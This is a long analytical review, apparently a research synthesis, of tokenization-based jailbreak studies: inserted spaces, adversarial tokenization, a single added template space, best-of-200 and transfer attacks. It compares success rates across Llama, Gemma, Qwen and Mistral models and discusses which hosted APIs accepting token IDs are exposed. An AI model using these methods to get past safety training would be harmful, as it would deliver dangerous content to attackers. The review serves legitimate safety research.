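Li and colleagues tested space insertion on 50 HarmBench requests, counting only those for which a refusing first word was initially more likely than a complying one. A request flipped when its logit gap turned negative, meaning that a complying first word had become more likely. A judge then read the responses to the flipped requests on four of the five models.

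| Model | Flipped | Judged | Fully harmful | Partly harmful | Harmful share of judged flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 of 41 (100%) | 41 | 5 | 11 | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 46 of 50 (92%) | 46 | 12 | 18 | 65% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 42 of 49 (86%) | 41 | 3 | 9 | 29% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41 of 49 (84%) | none | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 of 49 (80%) | 39 | 10 | 12 | 56% |

Across the four judged models, 18 percent of flips led to fully harmful answers and 30 percent to partly harmful ones.

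The flip rate is a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is. Gemma-3 flipped on every request, but only 5 of its 41 responses were fully harmful. Llama-3.1 flipped least often, yet 10 of its 39 responses were fully harmful. With about 40 responses per model, the harmful shares have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, so Mistral's share clearly differs from Qwen-3's but may not differ from Llama's.

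Multiplying the rates from the two stages gives a more useful measure, the share of requests that a model initially leaned toward refusing but ended up answering at least partly harmfully. This share was 60 percent for Mistral (30 of 50), 45 percent for Llama (22 of 49), 39 percent for Gemma (16 of 41) and 24 percent for Qwen-3 (12 of 49). Qwen-2.5 has no equivalent figure because nobody judged its responses.

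The flip rates are less certain than they appear in the first table. When Li and colleagues tested defenses, they ran what they describe as the same test on the same five models before any retraining, and three of the rates were lower. They also ran a version that replaced letters with digits instead of inserting spaces.

| Model | Spaces, main result | Spaces, second run | Digits for letters |
|---|---|---|---|
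| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 86% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 65% | 43% |

The paper does not explain the lower rates in the second run. Random variation in the models' answers can't be the cause, because computing the logit gap involves no sampling. Some part of the set-up probably changed between the runs. The claim that inserted spaces flip at least 80 percent of refusals in every model therefore holds only for the main result. In the second run, the minimum was 65 percent. Llama had the lowest rate in all three versions. Gemma flipped every time with inserted spaces but dropped to third with digits, so the order of the models depends partly on the type of edit.

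### Best-of-200 results

The flip test requires the model's logits because its search uses them to place each space. Li and colleagues also ran a best-of-200 attack, which requires only the model's responses, on 200 HarmBench requests. They again counted partly harmful answers as successes. The table also gives the number of requests each model answered without any attack.

| Model | Successes | ASR | Answered without an attack |
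|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 37.0% | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 70 | 35.0% | 96 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 28 | 14.0% | 57 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 17 | 8.5% | 21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 8.0% | 32 |

Llama had the highest ASR even though its first words were the hardest to flip. This mismatch mostly disappears when the flip test also counts harmful answers, which gives the order Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen-3. The best-of-200 order is the same except that Llama and Mistral, only 2 points apart, are swapped. Llama's refusals seem harder to overcome than Gemma's, but once Llama stops refusing, it is more likely to provide what the request asked for.

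Gemma shows the opposite pattern. In the earlier test, which edited a single safety-related word, Li and colleagues checked for refusal keywords and found that 83 percent of Gemma's refusals disappeared within 200 tries. In the full best-of-200 attack, the judge found harmful content for only 14 percent of requests. The tests use different edits and count different requests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Gemma often stops refusing without giving a harmful answer.

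Li and colleagues advise against relying on differences under 10 points, so the table supports dividing the models into two groups but not ranking all five. Llama and Mistral are at 35 to 37 percent, and the other three are at 8 to 14 percent. The two Qwen generations have nearly identical results, so there is no sign that the newer one resists fragmentation better, although the newer model tested was also smaller.

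These rates include requests that would have succeeded without any edits, and the study does not give a judged ASR for unedited requests. We can put a useful lower limit on the attack's contribution only for Llama. Even if all 20 requests that Llama answered without an attack had produced harmful answers, the other 54 successes must have come from requests it had refused, which is 30 percent of its 180 refusals. The other four models each answered more requests without an attack than there were successes with it, so the same calculation gives a lower limit of zero. The attack almost certainly contributed more than that, since the flip test produced harmful answers on Mistral, Gemma and Qwen-3 from requests where refusing had been ahead.

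In an appendix, Li and colleagues give a second figure for Mistral, a baseline ASR of 54.8 percent, without saying how they calculated it. No whole number of requests out of 200 gives that percentage, but 57 successes on the 104 requests that Mistral refused without an attack would. If this is the source, the other 13 of Mistral's 70 successes came from the 96 requests that it answered without an attack, a success rate of only 14 percent. That would be strange unless most of those 96 requests were harmless. The figure could also come from a different run. The 35.0 percent figure is safer to use because it matches a whole number of requests and appears in the main results.

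### One space at the end of the template

An earlier study, *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025), tested more models with a much simpler change, a single space added to the end of the chat template. The template is the fixed text that a program puts around a user's message, and it ends with a marker for the start of the model's answer. The space comes after that marker, so the request keeps its usual text and tokens. The change gives the model an unusual token, since a space rarely appears as a token of its own, but it is neither adversarial tokenization nor word fragmentation.

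Lin and colleagues discovered the effect through an error in another experiment. They then tested 100 AdvBench requests on 14 open models and counted a response as harmful if it contained no refusal keywords.

| Model | No added space | Added space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
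| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |

The rate rose sharply on nine of the 14 models. The changes on MPT and Llama 3 could be due to chance, and Falcon answered most of the requests even without the space. The keyword measure is less of a concern here than in some other studies, because Lin and colleagues read 80 outputs and judged that it had classified 74 correctly. They also found that other added characters were more likely than a space to produce gibberish.

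Seven of the 14 models share the Llama 2 tokenizer: the two Llama 2 models, Llama-7B, and both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco. Their rates with the added space range from 0 to 100 percent, so the tokenizer alone can't determine whether this attack works.

Lin and colleagues trace the difference to training. Llama 2 normally begins its answers with a space, so a space at that position is not unusual for it. To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space to the start of each example for only one copy. The copy trained without the spaces still failed on 99 percent of requests, while the copy trained with them failed on 23 percent. The second copy remained vulnerable to other added characters, so the training had made one unusual token familiar without fixing the general weakness.

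The proposed explanation for the attack is that a lone space usually comes before a number in training text, so adding one prompts the model to start a numbered list instead of refusing. In 10,000 samples of web text, a number followed at least 96 percent of lone spaces under five of the six tokenizers examined, but only 53 percent under Falcon's. The models' answers fit this explanation less well. After the added space, Guanaco-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B nearly always or usually began with a number, but ChatGLM, Falcon, Llama-7B and MPT never did. Llama-7B started every answer with another space, so a number may still have come next. The explanation seems incomplete for ChatGLM, whose answers mostly began with letters.

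*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) offers a more general explanation. It argues that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests in the user's message, but usually not to examine text already placed at the start of their own answer. The added space is in that position, which would explain why such a small change can have a larger effect than many edits to the request.

Some commercial services let customers supply the beginning of an answer, so Lin and colleagues could run the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The space did not help on either model. Claude's rate stayed at zero, and GPT-3.5's fell from 19 to 15 percent. Other single characters worked, and the most effective reached 33 percent on Claude and 58 percent on GPT-3.5. The abstract's claim of "the same behavior" in these two models is therefore true of single characters in general but not of the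 space.

### Newer models

None of the three studies tested the most recent generations, such as Llama 4 or Qwen3.8. Geh and colleagues presented their work at a conference in July 2025, and no one appears to have published a replication of their jailbreak results on newer models. The closest evidence is Ghosh and Jyothi's comprehension test, in which Gemma 3 and Qwen3 performed well with random tokens. It is unknown whether they also fail to refuse harmful requests in such tokens.

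The comprehension tests may even understate what an attacker could get. Harmful answers are usually free-form, and Zheng and colleagues found that models lost less accuracy when writing free-form answers than when answering multiple-choice questions. They suggest that a model writing a longer answer can rely on the ordinary tokens it has already produced.

Li and colleagues' word fragmentation results include Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, but only the 4-billion-parameter versions. Larger models from the same families could behave differently.

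### Why the studies can't be ranked together

Models from the Llama 3 generation appear in all three studies, with results from 3 to 80 percent.

| Test | Model | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added space | Llama-3-8B | No refusal keywords, one try | 3% of requests |
| Adversarial tokenization | Llama 3 | Response rated extremely harmful | 24% of AdvBench responses |
| Best-of-200 | Llama-3.1-8B | At least partly harmful within 200 tries | 37% of requests |
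| Inserted spaces | Llama-3.1-8B | Complying first word overtakes refusing one | 80% of requests leaning toward refusal |

The figure for inserted spaces here is more than three times the figure for adversarial tokenization, but the two count different things, so they don't show which attack is more effective. The tests also used different requests and different versions of Llama. Depending on the test, the attacker had access to the template, the token IDs, or only the text of the request.

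Tests that use the same model, requests and attack can still produce different results if their code differs. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing attacks, reports that correcting how the code handled tokens raised attack success rates by up to 28 percent on some models, with everything else unchanged.

The toy merges from earlier can reproduce one of these errors. Suppose a text ends in "gar" and an attack adds the letter "d". On its own, "d" is a single token, so checking only the added text reveals no problem. In the full text, the fifth merge joins "gar" and "d", so the model receives the token "gard" instead of a separate "d". Earlier implementations, including GCG's, checked only the suffix and missed such merges. Geh and colleagues followed the original implementation of GCG, so their comparison may make GCG look weaker than it is.

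Rankings within a single study avoid most of these problems, but they apply only to the attack tested. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested 56 jailbreak techniques on recent models and found that different models were vulnerable to different techniques. Of the three models that Geh and colleagues tested on AdvBench, Llama 3 was the most vulnerable to adversarial tokenization and the least vulnerable to FFA.

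## Whether the type of tokenizer matters

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models varied widely in how well they resisted the two attacks. These models differ in size and training as well as in their tokenizers, so the results can't show how much the tokenizer contributes. The main studies also treat all of them as using BPE, so they can't show whether models with other kinds of tokenizer are equally vulnerable.

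### From BPE to other methods

Geh and colleagues describe adversarial tokenization as a vulnerability of subword models in general, but they analyze only BPE vocabularies, which they chose because most current models use them.

WordPiece and Unigram vocabularies also allow many tokenizations of the same text. In a toy example, WordPiece splits "garden" into [gard, en], which leaves ten noncanonical tokenizations for an attacker to try. The BPE results don't show whether a WordPiece chat model would refuse a harmful request in such tokens, which depends on its training.

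The search for a good tokenization might need changes for a Unigram tokenizer. Geh and colleagues state that a series of small steps can lead from any BPE tokenization to any other. BPE builds each longer token from two shorter ones that normally stay in the vocabulary, so an attacker can split any such token in two. Unigram builds its vocabulary by deleting tokens. If it deleted "gar" and "ar" from the toy vocabulary but kept "gard", the only other way to spell "gard" would be letter by letter, and a search limited to small steps could miss it. A search with larger steps could still find that tokenization, so the attack would be less convenient but the model would be no safer.

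The tokenization method affects which edits break up a word. The table shows the toy word with a space, marked by a slash, in two positions. Unigram gives the same results as BPE here if we use the earlier token probabilities and assume small ones for the remaining tokens.

| Text | BPE and Unigram | Original tokens lost | WordPiece | Original tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden | gar, den | | gard, en | |
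| gar den | gar / den | none | gar / den | gard, en |
| gard en | gard / en | gar, den | gard / en | none |

The space that leaves the BPE tokens intact breaks both WordPiece tokens, and vice versa. An attacker who tries many random edits would probably find a position that breaks tokens under any of the three methods.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 14 tokenizers, includes an example in which a misplaced space turns the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) into "güns ayısı". The WordPiece tokenizer of Google's mBERT splits this into "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", while Llama 3.2's BPE tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Both break up the phrase, but only mBERT's tokenizer keeps "gün" (day) whole.

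### The tokenizers of five models

Li and colleagues tested word fragmentation mainly on five models, which probably use only four tokenizers. The published vocabulary sizes of Qwen 2.5 (151,665) and Qwen 3 (151,646) differ by only 19, which could be because one count includes special tokens that the other leaves out. Similar sizes don't prove that the entries match, but two unrelated vocabularies would be unlikely to be so close in size. The similar results for the two Qwen models are therefore weak evidence about whether the type of tokenizer matters.

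The study labels the Qwen tokenizers "tiktoken", the Llama and Mistral ones "SentencePiece", and Gemma's "Gemma". These labels name software packages rather than tokenization methods. Tiktoken runs BPE tokenizers, but Altıntaş and colleagues list SentencePiece for both Microsoft's Phi-3, which uses BPE, and Meta's XGLM, which uses Unigram. The SentencePiece label therefore doesn't show which method Mistral-7B uses, although Li and colleagues treat its tokenizer as BPE.

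The label appears to be wrong for Llama 3.1, since Meta took most of the vocabulary from tiktoken. Altıntaş and colleagues also list Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 as using BPE with nearly the same rules for splitting text into chunks, both based on GPT-4's. The main difference they note is that Qwen 3 separates every digit while Llama 3.2 groups digits in threes. On this evidence, Llama's tokenizer resembles Qwen's, which the study puts in a different category.

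The mistake affects one of the study's findings. Li and colleagues sort the models by how fragmentation damages refusal. They call the damage concentrated if restoring the clean internal state after a single layer recovers much of the logit gap, and distributed if this doesn't work at any single layer. They observe that both models labeled SentencePiece fall in the distributed group.

| Model | Tokenizer label | Layers favoring refusal | Two largest contributions from patching | Pattern |
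|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | tiktoken | 4 | 38%, 26% | Concentrated |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | tiktoken | 4 | 30%, 16% | Concentrated |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma | 6 | over 100%, 17% | Concentrated |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SentencePiece | 15 | 23%, 18% | Distributed |
| Mistral-7B | SentencePiece | 14 | 20%, 15% | Distributed |

With the Llama label corrected, both groups include models that use tiktoken. Both may also include models that use SentencePiece, because Altıntaş and colleagues list it as Gemma 2's tokenizer, and Gemma 3 probably kept it. If so, no link remains between the tokenizer software and the pattern.

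The pattern itself is also doubtful. The study calls damage concentrated when one layer contributes 16 percent or more and distributed when no layer contributes more than 11 percent, yet Llama and Mistral both have a layer at 20 percent or more. The main text applies the 11 percent limit only to late layers, but the top layers for the two Qwen models are not in the last 30 percent either. The number of layers that favor refusal separates the groups much better, but it seems to describe where refusal normally arises rather than how fragmentation damages it.

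Li and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of training. They suggest comparing models that share a tokenizer but had different safety training. Lin and colleagues' added-space test comes close to this. Its results varied widely among models with the Llama 2 tokenizer, which suggests that training matters a great deal, at least for that attack.

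Sources disagree about whether Gemma 2's tokenizer uses Unigram or BPE. Altıntaş and colleagues list it as Unigram, following Google's paper, but note that the implementation on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, uses BPE. The implementation is probably better evidence, since it is the code that splits the text. Gemma 2 was the model least affected by adversarial tokenization in the tests by Geh and colleagues. Even if it does use Unigram, that one result could not show that Unigram tokenizers are more resistant, because Gemma 2 also had its own safety training.

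### Token counts and text classifiers

Two other studies include WordPiece and Unigram, but neither tests whether chat models that use them are easier to jailbreak.

In *BitBypass*, Nakka and Saxena (2025) present an attack that encodes one sensitive word and instructs the model to decode it. They counted the tokens in their prompts with ten tokenizers, sorted into BPE, WordPiece, Unigram and tiktoken. The table shows the average token counts for a set of AdvBench requests and groups tokenizers with the same or nearly the same counts.

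| Tokenizers | Method | Plain request | Disguised prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3, RoBERTa, OPT | BPE | 21–23 | 527–529 | 23 to 25 times |
| GPT-4 | BPE | 19 | 452 | 24 times |
| BERT, DistilBERT, ELECTRA | WordPiece | 22 | 484 | 22 times |
| mBART | Unigram | 23 | 535 | 23 times |
| Pegasus | Unigram | 20 | 459 | 23 times |

The ten tokenizers amount to about five different ones. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have identical token counts, although the study puts them in different categories. RoBERTa and OPT differ from them by a constant one or two tokens, probably markers for the start and end of the text. The three WordPiece tokenizers also have identical token counts.

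The prompts became longer under every tokenizer, which Nakka and Saxena take as a sign that the attack heavily fragments words. But a ten-letter word takes up 89 characters in this encoding, and therefore at most 89 tokens, while the prompts grew by more than 430 tokens. Most of the increase must therefore come from something else, probably the text of the instructions, which would lengthen any prompt.

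The token counts also don't show whether the attack's success depends on tokenizer type. The attack succeeded on 48 to 78 percent of requests with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, but the study gives no token counts for any of these models. When Nakka and Saxena removed parts of the attack, they found that its success depended most on a set of rules in the instructions that restricted how the model could respond. This suggests that much of the attack's success came from the instructions, regardless of how the text was tokenized.

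The other study, *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025), comes from the AI security company HiddenLayer and concerns classifiers that screen text for spam, toxic language or attacks on a language model. It reports that slightly altered text could get past classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers but not those with Unigram. A possible reason is that Unigram compares complete ways of splitting a word, while the other two build up a split in steps and cannot revise an earlier step.

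This is a direct comparison of tokenizer types, but it is weak evidence about chat models. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier assigns the wrong label, while an attack on a chat model succeeds only if the model fails to refuse and also understands the request well enough to answer it. The two kinds of model also learn different tasks from different data, so a word that decides a classifier's label may have less influence on whether a chat model refuses. A classifier usually takes its tokenizer from the pre-trained model it is built on, so the classifiers with Unigram may have resisted the attack partly because of how their pre-trained models were trained.

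### An experiment that would isolate the tokenizer

A better test would train several models with the same architecture, starting weights and text but different tokenizers. All of them would then get the same instruction tuning and refusal examples. Before any attack, the researchers would check that the models understand ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones about equally well. Otherwise, a model could appear resistant only because it gives poor answers.

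The researchers would then run both attacks on each model with the same number of tries, and score refusals and harmful answers separately. They would also need to train each model more than once, because even models trained the same way differ by chance.

If the models failed at different rates, the tokenizer would be the likely cause, but not necessarily its algorithm. Two tokenizers can also differ in vocabulary size, training text and how they treat spaces and digits. To isolate the effect of the algorithm, the researchers would have to train BPE, WordPiece and Unigram tokenizers on the same text, with the same vocabulary size and the same rules for everything else.

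### Matched models with different tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues ran the pre-training part of such an experiment. They trained 14 models of about 1 billion parameters on text in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models had the same architecture and starting weights, and tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embedding. The models differed only in their tokenizers, which came from existing models.

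Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text in a token varies by tokenizer. The model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer trained on 452 gigabytes of text, while the byte-level model trained on 100. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained four models on equal amounts of text and report similar patterns of robustness.

Their test uses simple multiple-choice questions, such as completing "The capital of France is". Native speakers altered the questions with misspellings, missing spaces, unusual characters and other changes that affect the tokens. The score is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses:

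Drop = (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on clean text

A model that falls from 80 to 60 percent has a drop of 0.25. The table gives results for nine of the 14 tokenizers. "Noise" includes typing errors, spacing errors, lookalike characters and mistakes from scanned text.

| Tokenizer | Method | Vocabulary size | English spelling and grammar | English noise | Average of all tests |
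|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | Its own | 32,000 | .08 | .10 | .17 |
| ByT5 | Single bytes | 259 | .04 | .14 | .22 |
| Comma | BPE | 64,000 | .05 | .11 | .22 |
| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | .10 | .12 | .22 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | .11 | .18 | .24 |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | .11 | .15 | .26 |
| Qwen 3 | BPE | 151,646 | .14 | .16 | .26 |
| Gemma 2 | Disputed | 256,128 | .14 | .16 | .26 |
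| Tekken (Mistral) | BPE | 130,000 | .18 | .14 | .27 |

The type of tokenizer does not predict the result. BPE tokenizers average between .22 and .27, and the WordPiece, Unigram and byte tokenizers fall within that range.

XGLM, which uses a Unigram tokenizer, has a better average than Llama 3.2 only because of one test, which used decorative Unicode characters. XGLM converts such characters to ordinary ones before splitting the text, and a developer could add the same step to a BPE tokenizer. Without that test, both models average .23, so XGLM's results don't show an advantage for Unigram.

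TokenMonster did best by a clear margin. It can look ahead and revise a split, and it represents a word in fewer ways. For example, it treats "hello" the same with or without a space in front, while many tokenizers use two tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its result, although its model was also less accurate on clean text. If they are right, it could be worth testing whether consistency also helps against word fragmentation.

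The tokenizers from the families in the jailbreak studies averaged .26 or .27, while attack success rates in Li and colleagues' best-of-200 test ranged from 8 to 37 percent across the same families. The comparison is loose, since Tekken is newer than Mistral-7B's tokenizer and the averages come from a test of understanding, not refusal. But it suggests that most of the difference in vulnerability comes from something other than how well a model handles its tokenizer's fragments, and safety training is an obvious candidate.

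Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer's design affects robustness more than model size does. They base this partly on three models that use Llama 3.2's tokenizer, whose average drops were .26 at 300 million parameters, .26 at 1 billion and .22 at 7 billion. Their conclusion fits TokenMonster better than the other 13 tokenizers, whose average drops are all within .05 of each other, hardly more than the .04 gained by going from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

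These 14 models are base models, with only pre-training, and a multiple-choice test contains nothing to refuse. Researchers could give them all the same safety training and then run the attacks. The models might be too weak to write useful harmful answers, since they did little better than guessing on harder reading tests in several languages. Refusal rates and logit gaps would be more informative for models this small.

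### Byte-level models as a comparison

Adversarial tokenization is impossible against a model that reads single bytes, because each text has only one tokenization. ByT5's 259 tokens are the 256 possible bytes and three special tokens, so "garden" is always the same six tokens.

Words can still be fragmented in a byte-level model, but inserting a space in "garden" adds one token and leaves the other six unchanged. Byte-level chat models are therefore a useful test of the explanation that Li and colleagues propose. If inserted spaces weakened refusals as much in these models as in comparable BPE models, broken tokens could not be the main cause. If they weakened refusals much less, the explanation would gain support.

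Results for the byte-level model trained by Altıntaş and colleagues are mixed. Its performance dropped by .04 on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of .11 for all 14 models, as expected if broken tokens cause much of the harm. But it dropped by .14 on English noise, where the average was .15, so much of the damage from noisy text may have little to do with tokens. The byte-level model was also trained on the least text, which could have hidden some of its advantage.

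Converting an existing chat model to bytes, as *One Byte, One Token* does with a Qwen model, would allow a closer comparison using a much more capable model, since the versions before and after conversion would share most of their training. Researchers would first have to check that the converted model still refuses ordinary harmful requests, because conversion involves further training that could itself weaken refusal.

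## Which deployed systems are exposed

A tokenization attack threatens a deployed system only if an attacker can deliver it. Word fragmentation needs only a text box, but adversarial tokenization needs a way to send token IDs, so a service that accepts only text blocks it. Geh and colleagues' published search also needs the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.

| What the attacker can use | Adversarial tokenization | Word fragmentation |
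|---|---|---|
| A chat window or text-only service | No | Yes |
| A hosted service that accepts token IDs | Yes, with a suitable tokenization | Yes |
| A copy of the model's weights | Yes, including the search | Yes |

A system's exposure depends more on whether it accepts token IDs than on whether it returns probabilities. Someone with the weights of an open model can run the search on their own computer and send the result to a hosted copy that accepts token IDs, even if it doesn't return probabilities. An attacker without probabilities could also try tokenizations at random. This worked when Geh and colleagues tested it on a single harmful request, though they consider it inefficient.

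The same limit applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker adds an instruction to an innocent user's message. Geh and colleagues combined 11 user requests, 8 injected instructions and 5 target responses into 440 cases and generated 64 responses to each. Retokenizing the injected instruction consistently raised the success rate. In a real system, however, the attacker would have to insert the tokens after the tokenizer had run. An instruction hidden in a web page or an email arrives as text, so the tokenizer would replace the attacker's chosen token boundaries with its own, although any misspellings and inserted spaces would remain.

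### Services that accept token IDs

According to OpenAI's API reference, its completions endpoint, an older interface for generating text, accepts prompts as text or as arrays of tokens. The reference lists three models for the endpoint: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. The last two are base models without a chat model's safety training, so an attack has few refusals to bypass.

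OpenAI labeled the endpoint "legacy" in 2023 and announced that it had no plans to release new models there. Chat Completions, a later interface, takes a list of messages instead. The three remaining models may already be gone, since *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a list on a third-party website, gives their shutdown date as September 28, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* includes fine-tuned versions of the two base models among that year's shutdowns, which is consistent with the date but does not confirm it.

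Hosted open models are more exposed. Fireworks AI, which runs open models for customers, accepts prompts as arrays of integers, according to its documentation page *POST /completions*. This lets customers submit text they have already tokenized. Geh and colleagues mention fine-tuning and embedding jobs as legitimate reasons a customer might need token access.

In the experiments, the safety filters also received the same token IDs as the chat models. A hosting company could instead turn the IDs back into text before running its filter, which would then receive the request in ordinary tokens. The filters' higher miss rates on adversarial tokens therefore apply only to services that pass the attacker's token IDs straight to the filter.

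For open models, the attack also adds less risk than it might seem to, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less. Li and colleagues did this by accident in a pilot study when they fine-tuned models on a public safety dataset whose preferred answers were often just the less harmful of two. The resulting models refused only 8 to 17 percent of harmful requests. Adversarial tokenization, however, requires no retraining and works on a hosted copy that the attacker cannot modify.

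Closed models are harder to attack this way. Anthropic, Google and xAI do not appear to publish complete tokenizers for their flagship models. Even if their services accepted token IDs, an attacker would not know which IDs to send and would have no weights to run the search on.

None of these obstacles affects word fragmentation. Hughes and colleagues needed only text access for their best-of-N attacks on closed models from 2024. Their results show that closed systems can be vulnerable, but they don't measure how vulnerable current ones are.

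### One method or one input

An attack method can work on many models even if it has to produce a different input for each one. When a single input works on many models unchanged, researchers call this transfer. The results by model family are mostly about methods, because Geh and colleagues searched for a new tokenization on each model, and Li and colleagues chose where to insert spaces separately for each one.

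A token sequence cannot transfer to a model with another vocabulary, because the same token numbers represent different text there. For example, if one model numbers "gard" as 9 and "en" as 5, the sequence [gard, en] is encoded as 9, 5. In a model that uses 9 for "tu" and 5 for "lip", those numbers represent "tulip".

An attacker could send the same pieces using their token IDs from the second vocabulary, but only if that vocabulary contains both. Even then, the split might have no effect. In the toy example, [gard, en] is an unusual tokenization for the BPE model but the canonical one for WordPiece, so a WordPiece model's safety training would have used it throughout.

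The same text can be sent to any model, but a space that breaks up a word's tokens for one model may leave them intact for another. How well a fragmented request transfers between models should therefore depend partly on how similarly their tokenizers split text.

### How similarly tokenizers split text

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, compared the tokenizers of six models. Their attack adds text to a request, as GCG does, so it is neither adversarial tokenization nor word fragmentation, but the comparison is useful for both. They measured the overlap from vocabulary A to vocabulary B as the share of A's tokens that B also contains:

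Overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A|

They also split their attack texts with each tokenizer and calculated the share of resulting tokens that each pair of models had in common. The table shows some of the pairs. Its second measure comes from texts they had fitted to several models at once.

| From | To | Vocabulary overlap | Common tokens in the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Llama 3 | 100% | 100% |
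| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Qwen | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | Qwen | 86% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | Gemini | 85% | 89% |
| Llama 3 | Gemini | 67% | 83% |
| Llama 3 | Baichuan 2 | 34% | 80% |
| Gemini | Llama 3 | 33% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 2 | 12% | 81% |

The vocabulary overlap averages 49.0 percent across all pairs and depends heavily on direction. Llama 2 has only 32,000 tokens, so it could contain at most a quarter of Llama 3's 128,256. The figures for this pair are slightly inconsistent, because 60 percent of Llama 2's vocabulary is about 19,200 shared tokens, while 12 percent of Llama 3's is about 15,400. The comparison may have ignored the marks for leading spaces, which would make some different Llama 2 tokens look the same. The Gemini vocabulary could be a stand-in from Gemma, which has one of nearly the same size.

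The first three rows matter most for how broadly the jailbreak results apply. Llama 3 and Qwen both contain nearly all of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 vocabulary, and all three tokenizers split the test texts into the same tokens. The Qwen row is for the first generation, but Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 have vocabularies of almost exactly the same size, so they probably split English text the same way. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 are three of the five models in Li and colleagues' main tests, and their tokenizers may be nearly identical on English requests.

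On average, two models shared 84.0 percent of the tokens in an attack text, far more than the overlap between their vocabularies. This is probably because a short text uses mostly common tokens, which nearly every vocabulary contains, while the vocabulary measure gives equal weight to thousands of rare ones. Nurlanov and colleagues did not compare ordinary requests in the same way, so it is unclear whether their attack texts are unusual in this respect.

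The paper compares these texts with others fitted to a single model, which had 81.1 percent of tokens in common. It treats the difference as confirmation that fitting a text to several models uncovers patterns shared across vocabularies. But the texts are about 20 tokens long, so a difference of 3 percentage points is less than one token per text.

### Texts that carried over to closed models

Nurlanov and colleagues fitted their texts to open models and then tried them on three closed models, using up to 20 texts for each HarmBench request. A request counted as a success if a classifier judged any of the responses harmful. The best success rates were 82.9 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0 percent on GPT-4 Turbo. All the published rates match whole numbers out of 41 requests, so these would be 34, 21 and 9 successes.

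A single text can therefore work on models with different tokenizers, including models whose weights the attacker has never seen. Nurlanov and colleagues also claim that fitting a text across tokenizers is the main reason it transfers, but their own breakdown only weakly supports this. The table shows the number of successes out of 41 for the three cases in which they fitted texts to two open models.

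| Tokenizers of the two open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 29 | 5 | 14 |
| Different, first pair | 32 | 5 | 14 |
| Different, second pair | 32 | 6 | 19 |

Using two tokenizers instead of one gained between zero and five requests. The pairs also contain different models with different safety training, which could explain gains this small. The highest result on GPT-4 Turbo came from a set of three models with Llama 3 in place of Llama 2. The same change lowered the results on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 34 to 25 and on Gemini from 21 to 17, so greater tokenizer diversity can't be the whole explanation.

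These targets are also old. OpenAI has scheduled gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo in this test, for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Nurlanov and colleagues tested the models without the input and output filters that a company may add.

Fragmented requests may transfer between models less well than these optimized texts. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, variants that had worked once usually failed when sent to the same model again, so they are unlikely to work reliably on another. This gives a text-only service little protection, though, because an attacker can generate new variants for each model.

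### Why changes to the input can transfer

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representations, the lists of numbers it converts that input into. They argue that input attacks can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to respond to inputs in similar ways. Attacks on representations usually fail on a second model because it encodes the same information differently.

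They prove this for a simple case. Let a network compute

f(x) = w · φ(x)

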